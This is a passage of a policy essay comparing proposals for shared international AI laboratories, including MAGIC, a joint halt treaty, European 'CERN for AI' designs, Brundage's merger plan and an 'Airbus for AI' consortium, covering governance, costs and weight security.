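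The allies would also have good reasons to leave. Finke imagines an agreement that includes both NATO and China, with only weaker states outside. Even then, he worries that an outsider could buy enough chips to catch up. Building a frontier data centre has taken as little as about four months, so he would let members withdraw at four months' notice. With China outside from the start, members might want to give notice almost immediately.

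Some advantages would remain. Companies in member countries would stop racing each other, and thieves would have fewer places to steal the weights from. But the laboratory couldn't safely pause for long, and being able to pause is supposed to be the main benefit of having no competitors.

A small group of countries could still take the first step. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development passing national bans, followed by a treaty. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed in 2024, has a similar sequence, in which a core group of states could adopt a protocol that might create a joint research laboratory, but the rules should eventually apply everywhere. The danger is greatest between these steps, when the leading countries have stopped and others can still overtake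 them instead of joining them.

### Would one laboratory be safer than several companies?

If nearly every country did join, the laboratory would have the advantages that Forethought expects from a monopoly, namely freedom to slow down and fewer places to guard. Finke adds that companies claim to want to slow down and spend more on safety, but each fears that the others would overtake it.

The same concentration would create a single point of failure. One disloyal employee could steal the best model in the world, and one mistaken theory of safety could affect every advanced system. Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. But a network of nine would have more places to guard than the roughly four frontier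 projects that Belfield thought a monopoly would replace, so its extra security would have to come from better guards and common rules.

Forethought's worry that no competitor could check a monopoly's mistakes applies strongly to MAGIC. The project would allow some outside safety research, but nobody outside would have an equally advanced model for comparison. Its secrecy would make this worse, since a scientist who noticed a serious error could face prison for revealing it. The best remedy in Miotti's later work is a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which protects people who report unlawful or dangerous development to their government or a trusted international agency. For this to help, the agency would have to be independent of the laboratory.

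In *Taking control*, by contrast, Miotti proposes that MAGIC develop the most advanced AI, set the limits for everyone else, certify national regulators and maintain a "kill switch" for emergencies. Regulators would practise using the switch, for instance by withdrawing ChatGPT for a few minutes. The switch is a sensible precaution, but MAGIC, which would have the strongest interest in continuing its own research, would also have a large say in whether that research was safe. World leaders would share in the decision, but Miotti gives no rule for resolving disagreements between them and the scientists.

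The most serious objection is that the laboratory could become too powerful. Finke expects that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any one member state, and that few governments would want to create one. One reply is that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that on the present course, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is a good argument against leaving companies alone, but it doesn't show that MAGIC would be safe, because MAGIC would also give a small group control of the most powerful AI. Member governments would need their own inspectors and a way to stop the laboratory without its cooperation. I find the case for a monopoly fairly strong if it has those protections and nearly universal membership, but otherwise several regulated companies look safer.

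### A joint laboratory or a joint halt

Miotti soon emphasized the ban more. His draft treaty would forbid countries to develop, possess or use any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP. Taken literally, this would include models already on the market. The draft makes no exception for a joint laboratory. Members would only promise to negotiate about an agency that would enforce the treaty and research how to control powerful AI. That agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. In *Taking control*, Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign within a year of the November 2023 summit, but they did not.

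*A Narrow Path*, a longer plan that ControlAI's staff published in 2024, goes further. Its first phase would prevent superintelligence for 20 years, its second would build stable international institutions, and only its third would develop transformative AI under human control. The plan still includes a joint laboratory called GUARD. In an online discussion of the plan, one reader compared the core idea to a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors. Another objected that controlling large data centres wouldn't stop algorithms from improving.

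Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute try to solve that problem by restricting research as well. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would halt dangerous development everywhere rather than move it into a shared laboratory. They mention a joint project as an alternative but think halting is the only acceptable course, because nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence.

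| | Joint laboratory (MAGIC) | Joint halt (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Only the laboratory | Nobody |
| Smaller runs | National oversight above a lower threshold | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP |
| Chips | Tracking and export controls | Groups of more than 16 H100 equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Research | Advanced work inside the laboratory | A ban on work that leads towards superintelligence |
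| Leadership | Open to all countries, voting rules unspecified | A council that starts with the United States and China |
| Resumption | When the laboratory can prove its models safe | When the dangers have been dealt with, possibly after decades |

Because the halt would forbid anyone to build a dangerous model, governments wouldn't have to guard its weights or control how people use it. The halt would also avoid giving one organisation a permanent interest in going further. But the research ban would be intrusive. Inspectors would interview AI researchers, and intelligence agencies would watch for forbidden work among the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the right skills. Britain, Japan and other allies would have no seat on the council at first, although members could add them later.

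A laboratory would give countries more to gain from joining, and its scientists could study advanced systems directly. It might also give members a way to respond if a rival broke the rules. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders could one day have to choose between accepting the risk of a secret project and taking the risk of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

The two plans could also follow one another. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored project might be one of the conditions for lifting their halt. Finke thinks it would be easy to verify that such a project existed, but he rates the idea poorly on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by refusing. His own recommendation doesn't depend on a joint laboratory. The limits would last five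 years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end.

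## European plans for a CERN for AI

Most European proposals for a joint laboratory would put it under public control and let private developers continue their own work. The main aim is to make Europe less dependent on American companies. Scientists had been asking for a "CERN for AI" for years, but the phrase entered mainstream politics in 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed an AI research council that would pool Europe's resources much as CERN does.

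### How CERN works

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954. None of them could afford to compete alone with the United States or the Soviet Union, and their best physicists were leaving for America. CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, confines the laboratory to pure and fundamental research, rules out work for military purposes, and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

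CERN's member states govern it through a Council, which approves research programmes, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, each country sends two delegates, one representing its government and the other its scientists, but has a single vote. Most decisions need only a simple majority, although CERN tries to get as close to unanimity as it can. Members contribute in proportion to their net national income, so richer members pay more, but they don't get more votes. The annual budget is about 1.3 billion Swiss francs, or roughly €1.4 billion. CERN also has unusual legal protection. A CERN governance presentation (2017) lists inviolable premises and immunity from jurisdiction among its privileges.

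Some of CERN's model would suit a frontier AI laboratory. Legal immunity would ease part of the worry about host states, since the country with the data centres couldn't lawfully seize them, although it wouldn't stop a government willing to break the treaty. CERN also concentrates its equipment, as large training runs require. AI clusters should be quicker to build than accelerators. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on CERN's Large Hadron Collider over a decade, but Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, points out that builders can add AI chips and servers in modules.

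CERN's rule on publishing results is the worst fit for an AI project, because publishing a frontier model's weights would give rivals the model itself, whereas they learn only some physics from CERN's measurements of the Higgs boson. Visiting researchers would cause a similar problem. They come to CERN from universities all over Europe and take home what they have learned, which has been very good for European physics but would be a serious risk in a laboratory that must keep secrets.

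The commercial value of AI also makes CERN's example harder to follow. Equal votes probably work at CERN because members have little to fight over. Everyone can read the results, and nobody can sell the discoveries. A large country would be less willing to let smaller ones outvote it on who may sell a valuable AI model. The World Wide Web, CERN's most lucrative invention, is also an awkward precedent for a project that is supposed to enrich its members, because CERN gave it away and American companies made most of the money from it.

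### The Centre for Future Generations' plan and its price

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has produced the most detailed European design in two reports. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's purpose and cost, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institution would be designed.

The laboratory would aim to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning systems that are reliable and accountable. Juijn and colleagues would have Europe fund perhaps three to ten neglected approaches at once rather than try to beat American companies at their own methods, because those companies have more experience, better infrastructure and years of confidential research. One project might try to build AI with mathematical guarantees about what it can do. Another might study the patterns inside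 a neural network and learn to change its behaviour by altering them.

These approaches would still need a lot of compute. Juijn and colleagues expect that any method that works will need scaling up before it can compete, and they want to pursue several methods in parallel. Access to compute also tends to attract good researchers. Juijn and colleagues estimated that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to match the leading companies by 2026.

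| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at about €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million per megawatt |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
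| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

The proposal's electricity price and usage actually imply about €0.9 billion for energy, but the difference hardly affects the total. The proposal rounds its budget to €30–35 billion. Even the lower figure works out at €10 billion a year, more than seven times CERN's annual budget and about three-quarters of that of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

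Each superchip contains two B200 chips, so the order comes to 400,000 chips, or roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents. That is close to the million that Belfield projected for a model around 2028. It would have been a large increase for Europe, whose eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them in 2024, most of them older models. But it no longer looks like parity with the United States. With cooling, the laboratory would draw about 590 megawatts across as many as five sites, while a single American data centre, Colossus 2, has already reached about 946. Petropoulos and colleagues kept the €30–35 billion figure in January 2025. Reviving the plan now would require a new estimate, probably a much larger one.

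The Centre for Future Generations responds to doubts about money by arguing that the richest developer won't necessarily win, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with relatively modest resources. That example is encouraging for European researchers, but it also weakens the case for spending some €25 billion on data centres before anyone knows which approach works. Juijn and colleagues argue that a small investment is riskier, because customers will ignore second-rate models in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Their graph uses invented numbers, so it only illustrates the claim. They also say that a failed laboratory could recover much of its investment by renting out its chips, although the Centre puts the average life of an AI chip at only four years.

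The money would come from the EU budget, national governments and companies. Juijn and colleagues also consider joint EU borrowing, which raised more than €700 billion during the pandemic. The EU would have to repay such a loan, so the laboratory would need to earn money. Data-centre operators might invest in return for long contracts, and chip or drug companies in return for secure computing. The initial sum would cover only three years, and the Centre wants long commitments after that. It cites CERN, whose members promise at least seven years of funding.

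### Research on the ARPA model

The Centre's research model borrows more from ARPA than from CERN. ARPA, the US defence agency now called DARPA, funded the forerunner of the internet. It hires talented programme directors for a few years, gives each an ambitious problem and a budget, and lets them fund whichever universities or companies can help. Most projects can fail as long as a few succeed spectacularly. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended this model in his 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness.

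In the Centre's version, a prospective director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before independent experts. An approved programme would then run for five to seven years. The laboratory would spend at least a quarter of its compute and staff budget on basic research, to keep quick commercial projects from crowding it out. It would also employ systems engineers to look for practical uses and connect separate teams. They could help, for example, when a new algorithm needs a new kind of chip and neither group of researchers has much reason to start first.

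Open research programmes would be spread among universities and companies across Europe, which would also give more countries a share of the money. Programmes that were sensitive or needed a close-knit team for years would stay in-house. This is a sensible way to combine openness with secrecy, but the part of the laboratory building frontier models would look much less like ARPA than the rest. It is too early to tell whether Europe can copy the ARPA model. Britain founded its version in 2023, and Germany freed its own from most bureaucratic restrictions only at the end of that year.

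Juijn and colleagues divide security in a similar way, using the five-level RAND scale that Belfield cites. Open research would need only levels 1 and 2. Models with dangerous abilities and some cybersecurity work would get levels 3 and 4. The laboratory would keep the weights in central storage, limit which employees could access them and occasionally test the employees' integrity.

Juijn and colleagues expect a project of this size to attract attackers with budgets of roughly $1 million to $10 million. That estimate seems low, since a hostile government might spend far more to obtain the product of a €30 billion programme. RAND's security level 4 also isn't meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations. Juijn and colleagues accept that the laboratory might later need level 5, but an upgrade would not help with model weights that had already been stolen.

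### Members, votes and a legal shortcut

The founders would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. London, Zurich and Toronto are major centres of AI research, and the three governments could contribute substantial sums. The United States would not be a founder. Petropoulos and colleagues present growing American isolationism as a reason for Britain and the EU to work together.

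Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and take part only in lower-security work, such as basic research or products that run in the cloud. Applicants might have to meet standards on democracy and the rule of law. The laboratory could suspend a member's votes, cut its access or expel it for leaking technology or deliberately obstructing the mission. CERN has shown that a scientific organisation can act against a state. As Chatham House notes, its Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

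Each full member would nominate one political representative to the governing board, subject to approval by a supermajority. Petropoulos and colleagues would not include scientific delegates. They think AI has become so political that governments would try to influence a board of scientists anyway, and they would prefer that influence to be open. Voting power would depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might also have a seat, to break ties.

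The board would appoint the Executive Director, decide on new members, and approve major decisions to scale up or release a model. The director and four colleagues would handle everything else. Two boards of outside experts would help the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory, publish some of its findings, and plan how the rules should tighten as AI became more powerful. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger models and their release, and check that the laboratory followed its own safety rules.

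This gives governments better information than they would have in most of the American-led designs, but neither expert board could stop a release that the governments wanted. Petropoulos and colleagues also don't say how much weight financial contributions would have in votes or how large a supermajority would be. Unlike with MacAskill's shares, readers therefore can't work out which countries could block a decision. Petropoulos and colleagues do suggest that strategic decisions, including those about expansion, could need a supermajority of the founders as well as of all full members.

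The Centre wants to avoid a new treaty in order to move quickly. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to create "joint undertakings" for research. The Good Lobby, which the Centre asked to compare six legal models, found that a joint undertaking fit best. A joint undertaking can take money from governments and companies, sell products, distribute profits and pay competitive salaries. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's supercomputers, began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. It is a weaker example for hiring, because it adopted restrictive employment rules and had only 36 staff in 2023.

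The shortcut has a drawback for members outside the EU. An EU regulation sets up a joint undertaking. National ministers adopt that regulation and can amend it in the EU's Council, where Britain, Switzerland and Canada have no seat. The EU could therefore change the laboratory's rules without their consent, even if they had votes on its board, much as the US Congress ended wartime nuclear cooperation without asking Britain. The three countries would be wise to ask for a separate agreement protecting their rights.

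### Releasing and selling the models

The Centre for Future Generations proposes that the laboratory share its models less openly as they become more dangerous. At first it would publish the weights, so that small companies could build on them for free. Once publication became too risky, it would license the weights for a fee to trusted companies, which would serve the customers. For models that posed extreme security risks, the laboratory would keep the weights in-house, run the models itself and sell structured access.

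The licensing stage has the same weakness as Belfield's licensed national copies, because one careless company could let the weights be stolen. But the European laboratory could at least withdraw its most dangerous models from licensing.

Members would share the proceeds as shareholders. Juijn and colleagues want a system that helps smaller countries while still encouraging larger ones to invest more, but they don't say how it would do both. Reddel and Pataki mention dividends from commercial models in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. The Centre thinks revenue from running the most powerful models could eventually exceed the cost of the research. The governments that approved each release would then also profit from it, which might expose the laboratory to some of the commercial pressure it was founded to escape.

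### CAIRNE's six conditions

CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, thinks officials have used CERN's name without adopting its substance. CAIRNE's chair, Hoos, and deputy chair, Irgens, list six attributes that they believe made CERN succeed, and the Centre's design has some of them.

| CAIRNE's condition | The Centre's design |
|---|---|
| An intergovernmental organisation founded by treaty | No: a joint undertaking under EU law |
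| Independence from industry, single states and the Commission, with public money only | Partly: governments hold the votes, but companies contribute and the Commission may break ties |
| A political and a scientific delegate from each member | No: political delegates, with separate expert boards |
| Large, stable, long-term funding bound by treaty | Partly: large, but estimated for only three years |
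| Concentration in one place | Mostly: one centre for staff and one to five for computing, with open research spread across Europe |
| Scientists who visit from every member and then go home | Partly: in open research, much less in secret work |

Hoos and Irgens base their argument on one success, CERN, and don't compare it with organisations that had the same six attributes and did badly, so it's hard to know which attributes mattered. Their insistence on a treaty is well founded, because a treaty would protect the non-EU members and keep funding in place after elections. But it would take longer, and AI changes faster than particle physics. Their ban on private money is harder to defend at this scale. Governments alone would have to find more than €10 billion a year, which would still be under 2% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

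Their complaint about the Commission is fair. Von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", and the Commission has since compared two programmes to a CERN for AI. The AI Gigafactories are large computing centres in different parts of Europe, and AI for Science is mostly a set of Horizon Europe grants. Neither creates an independent organisation with its own treaty, staff and research programme. The Centre similarly criticises the earlier AI Factories. They can help start-ups and academics, but they have no common research strategy, and each could spend at most €400 million on compute, enough for about 5,000 superchips.

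EFAI, the laboratory that seven governments and the Commission launched in December 2026, comes closer, because it is a separate research organisation with a mission of its own. But it has no treaty, and private partners are to provide most of its first-phase budget, so it fails CAIRNE's test on public money. (The governments' 100 million hours of chip time a year would partly redress the balance. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, five years of it would be worth €1 billion.)

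EFAI is also much smaller than the Centre's plan. Its first-phase budget is a little over €200 million a year, about 2% of what Juijn and colleagues thought necessary, and its chip time is equivalent to about 11,400 chips, compared with their 400,000. It could still do valuable research on neglected methods, which was the Centre's first priority. But it couldn't train a model that competes with the best American ones unless those methods proved dramatically more efficient.

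### Brundage's merger of companies and countries

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses the name "CERN for AI" for a much larger project. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes that a growing group of countries and companies merge their frontier work into one civilian project, which would eventually overtake everyone else. The merger would provide the freedom to slow down that other authors expect from a monopoly, and would let the best security engineer and the best safety researcher work on the same system. Brundage expects the combined compute, staff and secrets to keep the project ahead, and doesn't propose a ban on rivals.

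He insists on doing things in order:

1. The members develop secure chips and data centres, up to RAND's fifth level.
2. They pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building more capable AI. Companies test each other's models, and the public has a say in how much risk is acceptable.
3. They combine compute and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They distribute the benefits around the world, through remote access and, where it is safe, weaker models that others can run themselves.

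The steps would overlap, but Brundage wants as much of the security work as possible to come first, because otherwise thieves could steal whatever the project built. The European design starts with lower security and raises it as the models improve. Brundage's order is safer if it works, but the project's members would still be advancing their own models during the first two steps, and his plan has no way to make them wait.

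A single project could also give a few people enormous power. Brundage proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading out the decisions about it, for example by requiring more parties to agree when the stakes are higher. He worries that a country with a secret AI programme might use its vote to slow the joint one down, so he suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random. They would have no rival project to protect, though they would depend heavily on the project's own experts to understand the issues.

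Brundage says he doesn't know how to treat military uses, and he leaves the commercial terms for the reader to work out. He thinks the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that addresses doubts about feasibility, especially doubts about the interests of companies and governments.

The Centre's blueprint, which thanks Brundage for his input, answers many of his questions about membership, voting and legal form. It can do so partly because it doesn't need OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to join. Brundage's version does, and his reasons for them to join are fairly weak. He suggests that they might prefer a joint project to harsh regulation or nationalisation, and that chipmakers might gain sales. A company that expects to win the race has little use for either offer unless the threat of regulation is real. Besides a better organisational design, the plan still needs a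 way to make the leading companies worse off if they stay out.

### Is a CERN for AI a distraction?

In 2026 some AI safety advocates argued against the whole idea. They said governments might realistically fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but this would do little for safety because those companies would carry on as before. They thought a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause would help a great deal, but saw almost no chance of it. They wanted governments to work first on a treaty with "red lines", or binding limits that no developer may cross, and then on an inspectorate similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

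The argument assumes that the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It is more persuasive to people who expect catastrophic risks within a few years, since a laboratory founded in 2027 might produce its first important results too late. Someone who expects slower progress, or who thinks no developer yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, has more reason to fund research now.

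Historical precedent supports the critics less than they claim. The IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, so nuclear governance is a poor example of countries agreeing on rules before building an institution, though critics cite it as one. The EU's AI Act is a better example, because the EU passed it before settling all the technical thresholds and set up an office to work on them later.

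A laboratory and a treaty are compatible. Chatham House sees a CERN for AI as a possible complement to regulation and treaties, and Juijn and colleagues say that Europe can't "bank on regulation alone". Treaty inspectors would need ways to measure dangerous abilities and to check a data centre without exposing the model inside it. The Centre's hardware programme includes tamper-resistant features that could help verify how people use AI chips, and Brundage wants similar tools. A public laboratory would also employ people who had trained large models and didn't work for the companies under inspection.

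That is a good reason to fund the research, but most of it wouldn't require a €30 billion frontier laboratory. The critics seem right that the Centre's plan is a poor way to reduce the danger from models that others are building. It makes more sense as protection against dependence on American models. When Washington cut off access to Mythos in June 2026, a treaty on red lines would not have helped European customers, but a European model might have, if it were good enough to replace Mythos.

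Chatham House describes a cheaper version that would build no frontier models and focus on studying the safety of other developers' models. It would need access to the companies' best systems and to details of their training data and design, and the companies would have commercial reasons to refuse. Companies have voluntarily promised to open their models to outside researchers, but Chatham House doubts that these promises will mean much without legal requirements. Such a safety laboratory would therefore depend on the binding rules that the critics want in place first.

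## A multinational company modelled on Airbus

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers combine their national efforts in one company, which would compete with American and Chinese AI developers as Airbus competed with Boeing. Middle powers are countries that have substantial AI talent, money or industry but can't sustain frontier development alone. The company would be a business from the start, whereas the Centre for Future Generations wants a European laboratory that does research first and sells some of the results. Its suggested members include Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain.

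### How Airbus worked

In the 1960s a few American firms, led by Boeing, dominated the market for airliners. European manufacturers built competing aircraft and sold too few of each to bring their costs down. In September 1967 Britain, France and West Germany agreed to develop the A300 airliner together. Britain withdrew in 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell, but the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a contractor for the wings, with financial help from West Germany. The French and German partners founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970, and Spanish and British companies joined later.

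| | France | West Germany | Britain | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 plan | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | – |
| 1970 | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| 1971 | 47.9% | 47.9% | – | 4.2% |
| 1979 | 37.9% | 37.9% | 20% | 4.2% |

Tan and colleagues mention that Britain joined Airbus later but not that it had withdrawn earlier. The withdrawal is just as relevant to a project that needs governments to stay.

Airbus Industrie had a small headquarters that managed the design, sold the aircraft and looked after customers. The partners made the parts in their own factories, roughly in proportion to their ownership. France built the cockpit and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse, Germany built most of the fuselage, Britain built the wings and Spain built parts of the tail. As an owner, each partner wanted cheap parts, but as a supplier it wanted a high price for its own. The partners had good reason to hide their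 true costs from each other, and they ended the arrangement in 2001 by merging their Airbus factories into one company.

Governments funded most of the development of the early models with loans known as launch aid. The manufacturer repaid them through a levy on each aircraft it sold, so governments lost money if an aircraft failed and could profit if it sold well. Britain lent £250 million for the A320 in 1984 and has since recovered more than that.

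Airbus was slow to succeed. It sold almost no aircraft in 1976, when unsold A300s were parked in Toulouse, and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding. The United States attacked the loans as unfair subsidies, and in 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed it to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. The organisation also ruled against American support for Boeing. An AI company with similar loans might provoke the same dispute with the United States, which controls much of its chip supply.

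National divisions still caused problems after the merger. On the A380, a giant airliner, engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used incompatible versions of the same design software, and the German wiring didn't fit. This contributed to a delay of about two years. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021, after delivering 251.

### A shared company with national "flag carriers"

In Tan and colleagues' plan, each country first chooses a national entity with strong political support and frontier skills in at least one part of AI development. It could be a company such as France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, a regional coalition such as New Nordics AI, or a new public-private partnership. These entities then set up a Public AI Company, which handles pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of training), shares out compute and expertise, and runs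 marketing and product strategy. Customers would get "one API, not twenty", so their software could use the models through a single connection.

The national entities would resemble flag carriers like Iberia or Japan Airlines, which buy aircraft from a common manufacturer and run their own services. Spain, for example, might choose the Barcelona Supercomputing Center as its national entity. The Public AI Company would pre-train a base model, perhaps on a cluster in France, so the weights would initially be on French machines. Tan and colleagues don't say where training would take place, who would hold the finished weights or whether the company would own them.

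Barcelona then trains the model further on Spanish and Catalan text, local records and examples of good answers. National entities are supposed to own the versions they adapt and run them in local data centres, so Barcelona presumably receives a full copy of the base weights. Spanish hospitals and schools send their queries to machines in Spain, so no foreign government can end the service by switching off a data centre abroad.

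A year later the company finishes a better base model, and Barcelona has to adapt that one too. If Spain left the consortium then, it would still be able to run the old version, though a licence might forbid it. Tan and colleagues do not specify exit terms, ownership shares or voting rules, and they do not say how to protect ten or more national copies from theft.

The proposal deliberately leaves the company's structure to the laboratories that join. It could be a merger, a federation of largely independent members, or a cooperative like the early Visa, which its member banks owned, though the proposal says the arrangement will probably be bespoke. Leaving this open is reasonable for a first proposal, but the structure will determine whether Spain would be a part-owner with a say in the next model, or only a customer with a copy of the previous one.

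### Why a company?

Tan and colleagues compare five existing ways to get advanced AI by whether each is competitive, creates public value and protects sovereignty. In their judgement, importing private models meets only the first criterion, national laboratories and research consortia meet only the other two, and open models and national champions have mixed results. They don't rate the Public AI Company on the same scale.

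Supporters of the Airbus model complain mainly that nobody's income in a research consortium depends on making something people use. Twenty partners divide a fixed grant, and each pursues its own research agenda. Public laboratories have some of the world's best supercomputers, but they lack risk capital and product skills, and they worry more about copyright lawsuits than companies do. A company that depended on revenue from customers would have to choose one product and drop what didn't sell.

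Private champions have different problems. According to mid-2025 figures that Tan and colleagues cite, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had under 4% even in France. Foreign companies can also buy a champion that has received public support, as the American chipmaker AMD did with Finland's Silo AI, which had used public supercomputers.

The final argument is that private investors will put less into advanced AI than it is worth to society, because it has features of a public good. One person's use of a model's weights doesn't use them up, and much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. Tan and colleagues note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the organisation had looked for public funding before taking private investment and found no interest.

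These are good reasons for public funding and for caring about customers, but they are weaker evidence that a company backed by several governments would behave commercially. Tan and colleagues recognise this danger and want managers to base decisions on customers' needs, with no permanent national quotas for contributions. But Airbus's partners kept roughly fixed shares of the work for decades, and governments paying for an AI company would probably want jobs and data centres in return.

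### Starting with four laboratories

Tan and colleagues advise starting with four laboratories to keep the politics manageable, though elsewhere in the proposal they say that two would be enough. They think ten people could build a first product in three months with about 100,000 hours of chip time, at a cost of roughly $150,000. That much chip time equals about 46 chips running continuously for three months. It could be enough to adapt existing open models and put them online, but not to train a frontier model.

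Tan and colleagues say there are already enough good open models to start with, so the company should first find users, collect data from them and perhaps launch a model with a public project such as Swiss AI or OpenEuroLLM. A $2 billion training run could come later. The cheap first stage would test whether laboratories can share a product and whether anyone wants it, but not whether governments would pay for the more expensive stage or agree on where to build the computing cluster.

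They also want clear milestones and a plan to close the company if it doesn't grow, but they warn that big public projects need stable, long-term support. These aims are hard to combine, since a strict sales target might well have closed Airbus in 1976.

### Could it run like a water company?

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues suggest that some national entities could operate as public utilities. A regulator lets a water company earn a fixed return on its pipes and treatment plants, while limiting what customers pay. An AI utility would earn its return on its computing clusters, research facilities and shared data. The utility would have to offer everyone affordable access to its models and accept audits of their safety and alignment. In exchange, it might get cheap public power, faster building permits and preferential access to public data.

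Chips and models lose their value much faster than pipes, so Tan and colleagues suggest recovering their cost over two or three years. Suppose a utility spends €1 billion on a cluster and the regulator allows a 6% return. In the first year, customers would owe about €93 million if they repaid the cost evenly over 30 years, but about €393 million if they repaid it over three. Both figures exclude electricity and staff.

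A water company can charge enough to recover its costs because its customers have no other supplier, but users of a national AI service could easily switch to ChatGPT. Tan and colleagues argue that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several, because training is expensive and extra users cost little. But several companies still compete at the frontier, and a Spanish regulator couldn't stop people in Spain from using their products. The utility might therefore need permanent subsidies or guaranteed public contracts. Tan and colleagues themselves warn that utilities can innovate slowly, invest too much or too little, and gain undue influence over their regulators.

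### Where aircraft and AI differ

Tan and colleagues see three main parallels between the two industries: a few American firms dominated both, entry was extremely expensive, and governments considered the technology vital to national power. Boeing's 747 programme cost $1–2 billion in the late 1960s, or roughly $10–20 billion today. Tan and colleagues cite a projection that the largest AI training runs would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027.

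An AI training run is harder to divide between sites than the building of an aircraft, however. Britain can build a wing and send it to Toulouse because the engineers agree beforehand where it will meet the fuselage. In a training run, all the chips adjust the same set of weights and must keep combining their results, which is why training slowed down so much in the multi-site experiment that Belfield cites.

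Tan and colleagues would instead divide the work by stage. One member might specialise in pre-training and others in evaluation, fine-tuning or running the models, and the roles could change as members' abilities developed. This could work, but power would be less evenly spread than at Airbus. When Britain withdrew in 1969, Hawker Siddeley kept its place because its partners needed its wings. A laboratory that only evaluated models would be much easier to replace than the one with the largest cluster and the base weights.

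The national champions are also rivals. Mistral and Cohere both sell to businesses, and each would have to let a shared company decide on products and branding. Tan and colleagues reply that private firms won't cooperate on their own, so governments must bring them together, choose partners carefully and give them a common mission. Cohere's planned merger with Aleph Alpha suggests that two national champions can instead combine through an ordinary business deal, with public investment but without a consortium of states.

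Free open models reduce demand for a new supplier. Airlines in 1970 had no free source of aircraft, whereas a government can download a strong model and adapt it without paying for pre-training. Tan and colleagues reply that the best models aren't open, and that running an open one for millions of people is still expensive. They add that in 2025 the leading open models came from Meta and a Chinese hedge fund, so relying on them left production abroad. These points justify a public company that runs and adapts models. The case for pre-training new ones depends mostly on the fear that foreign developers will stop publishing theirs, or that open models will stay too far behind.

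Airbus also had fewer customers to persuade, and many of them were state airlines. AI developers have hundreds of millions of users, so governments can't guarantee demand in the same way, although public services could promise to use the company's models. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments should mainly support supply, by investing in compute, talent and models. They also accept that an AI company would have to move much faster than an aircraft maker. Launch aid would suit it badly because a model may be out of date within a year or two, whereas the A320 has had almost forty years of sales to repay its loans.

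The proposal now looks too optimistic about timing. Tan and colleagues thought in August 2025 that speculative money for frontier training was starting to run out, giving a public company the chance to become a "global contender" immediately. They counted more than $18 billion of public AI commitments across the G7 countries in 2024–25, about a fortieth of what four American companies later planned to invest in 2026 alone.

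### Project Tapestry: a shared base without a shared cluster

Nobody has built the Public AI Company, but some projects are testing parts of the idea. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in April 2026 with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. Vietnam is an early participant in Tapestry, and a researcher from the Chinese model developer GLM attended its first planning workshop in May, so the project isn't an alliance of democracies.

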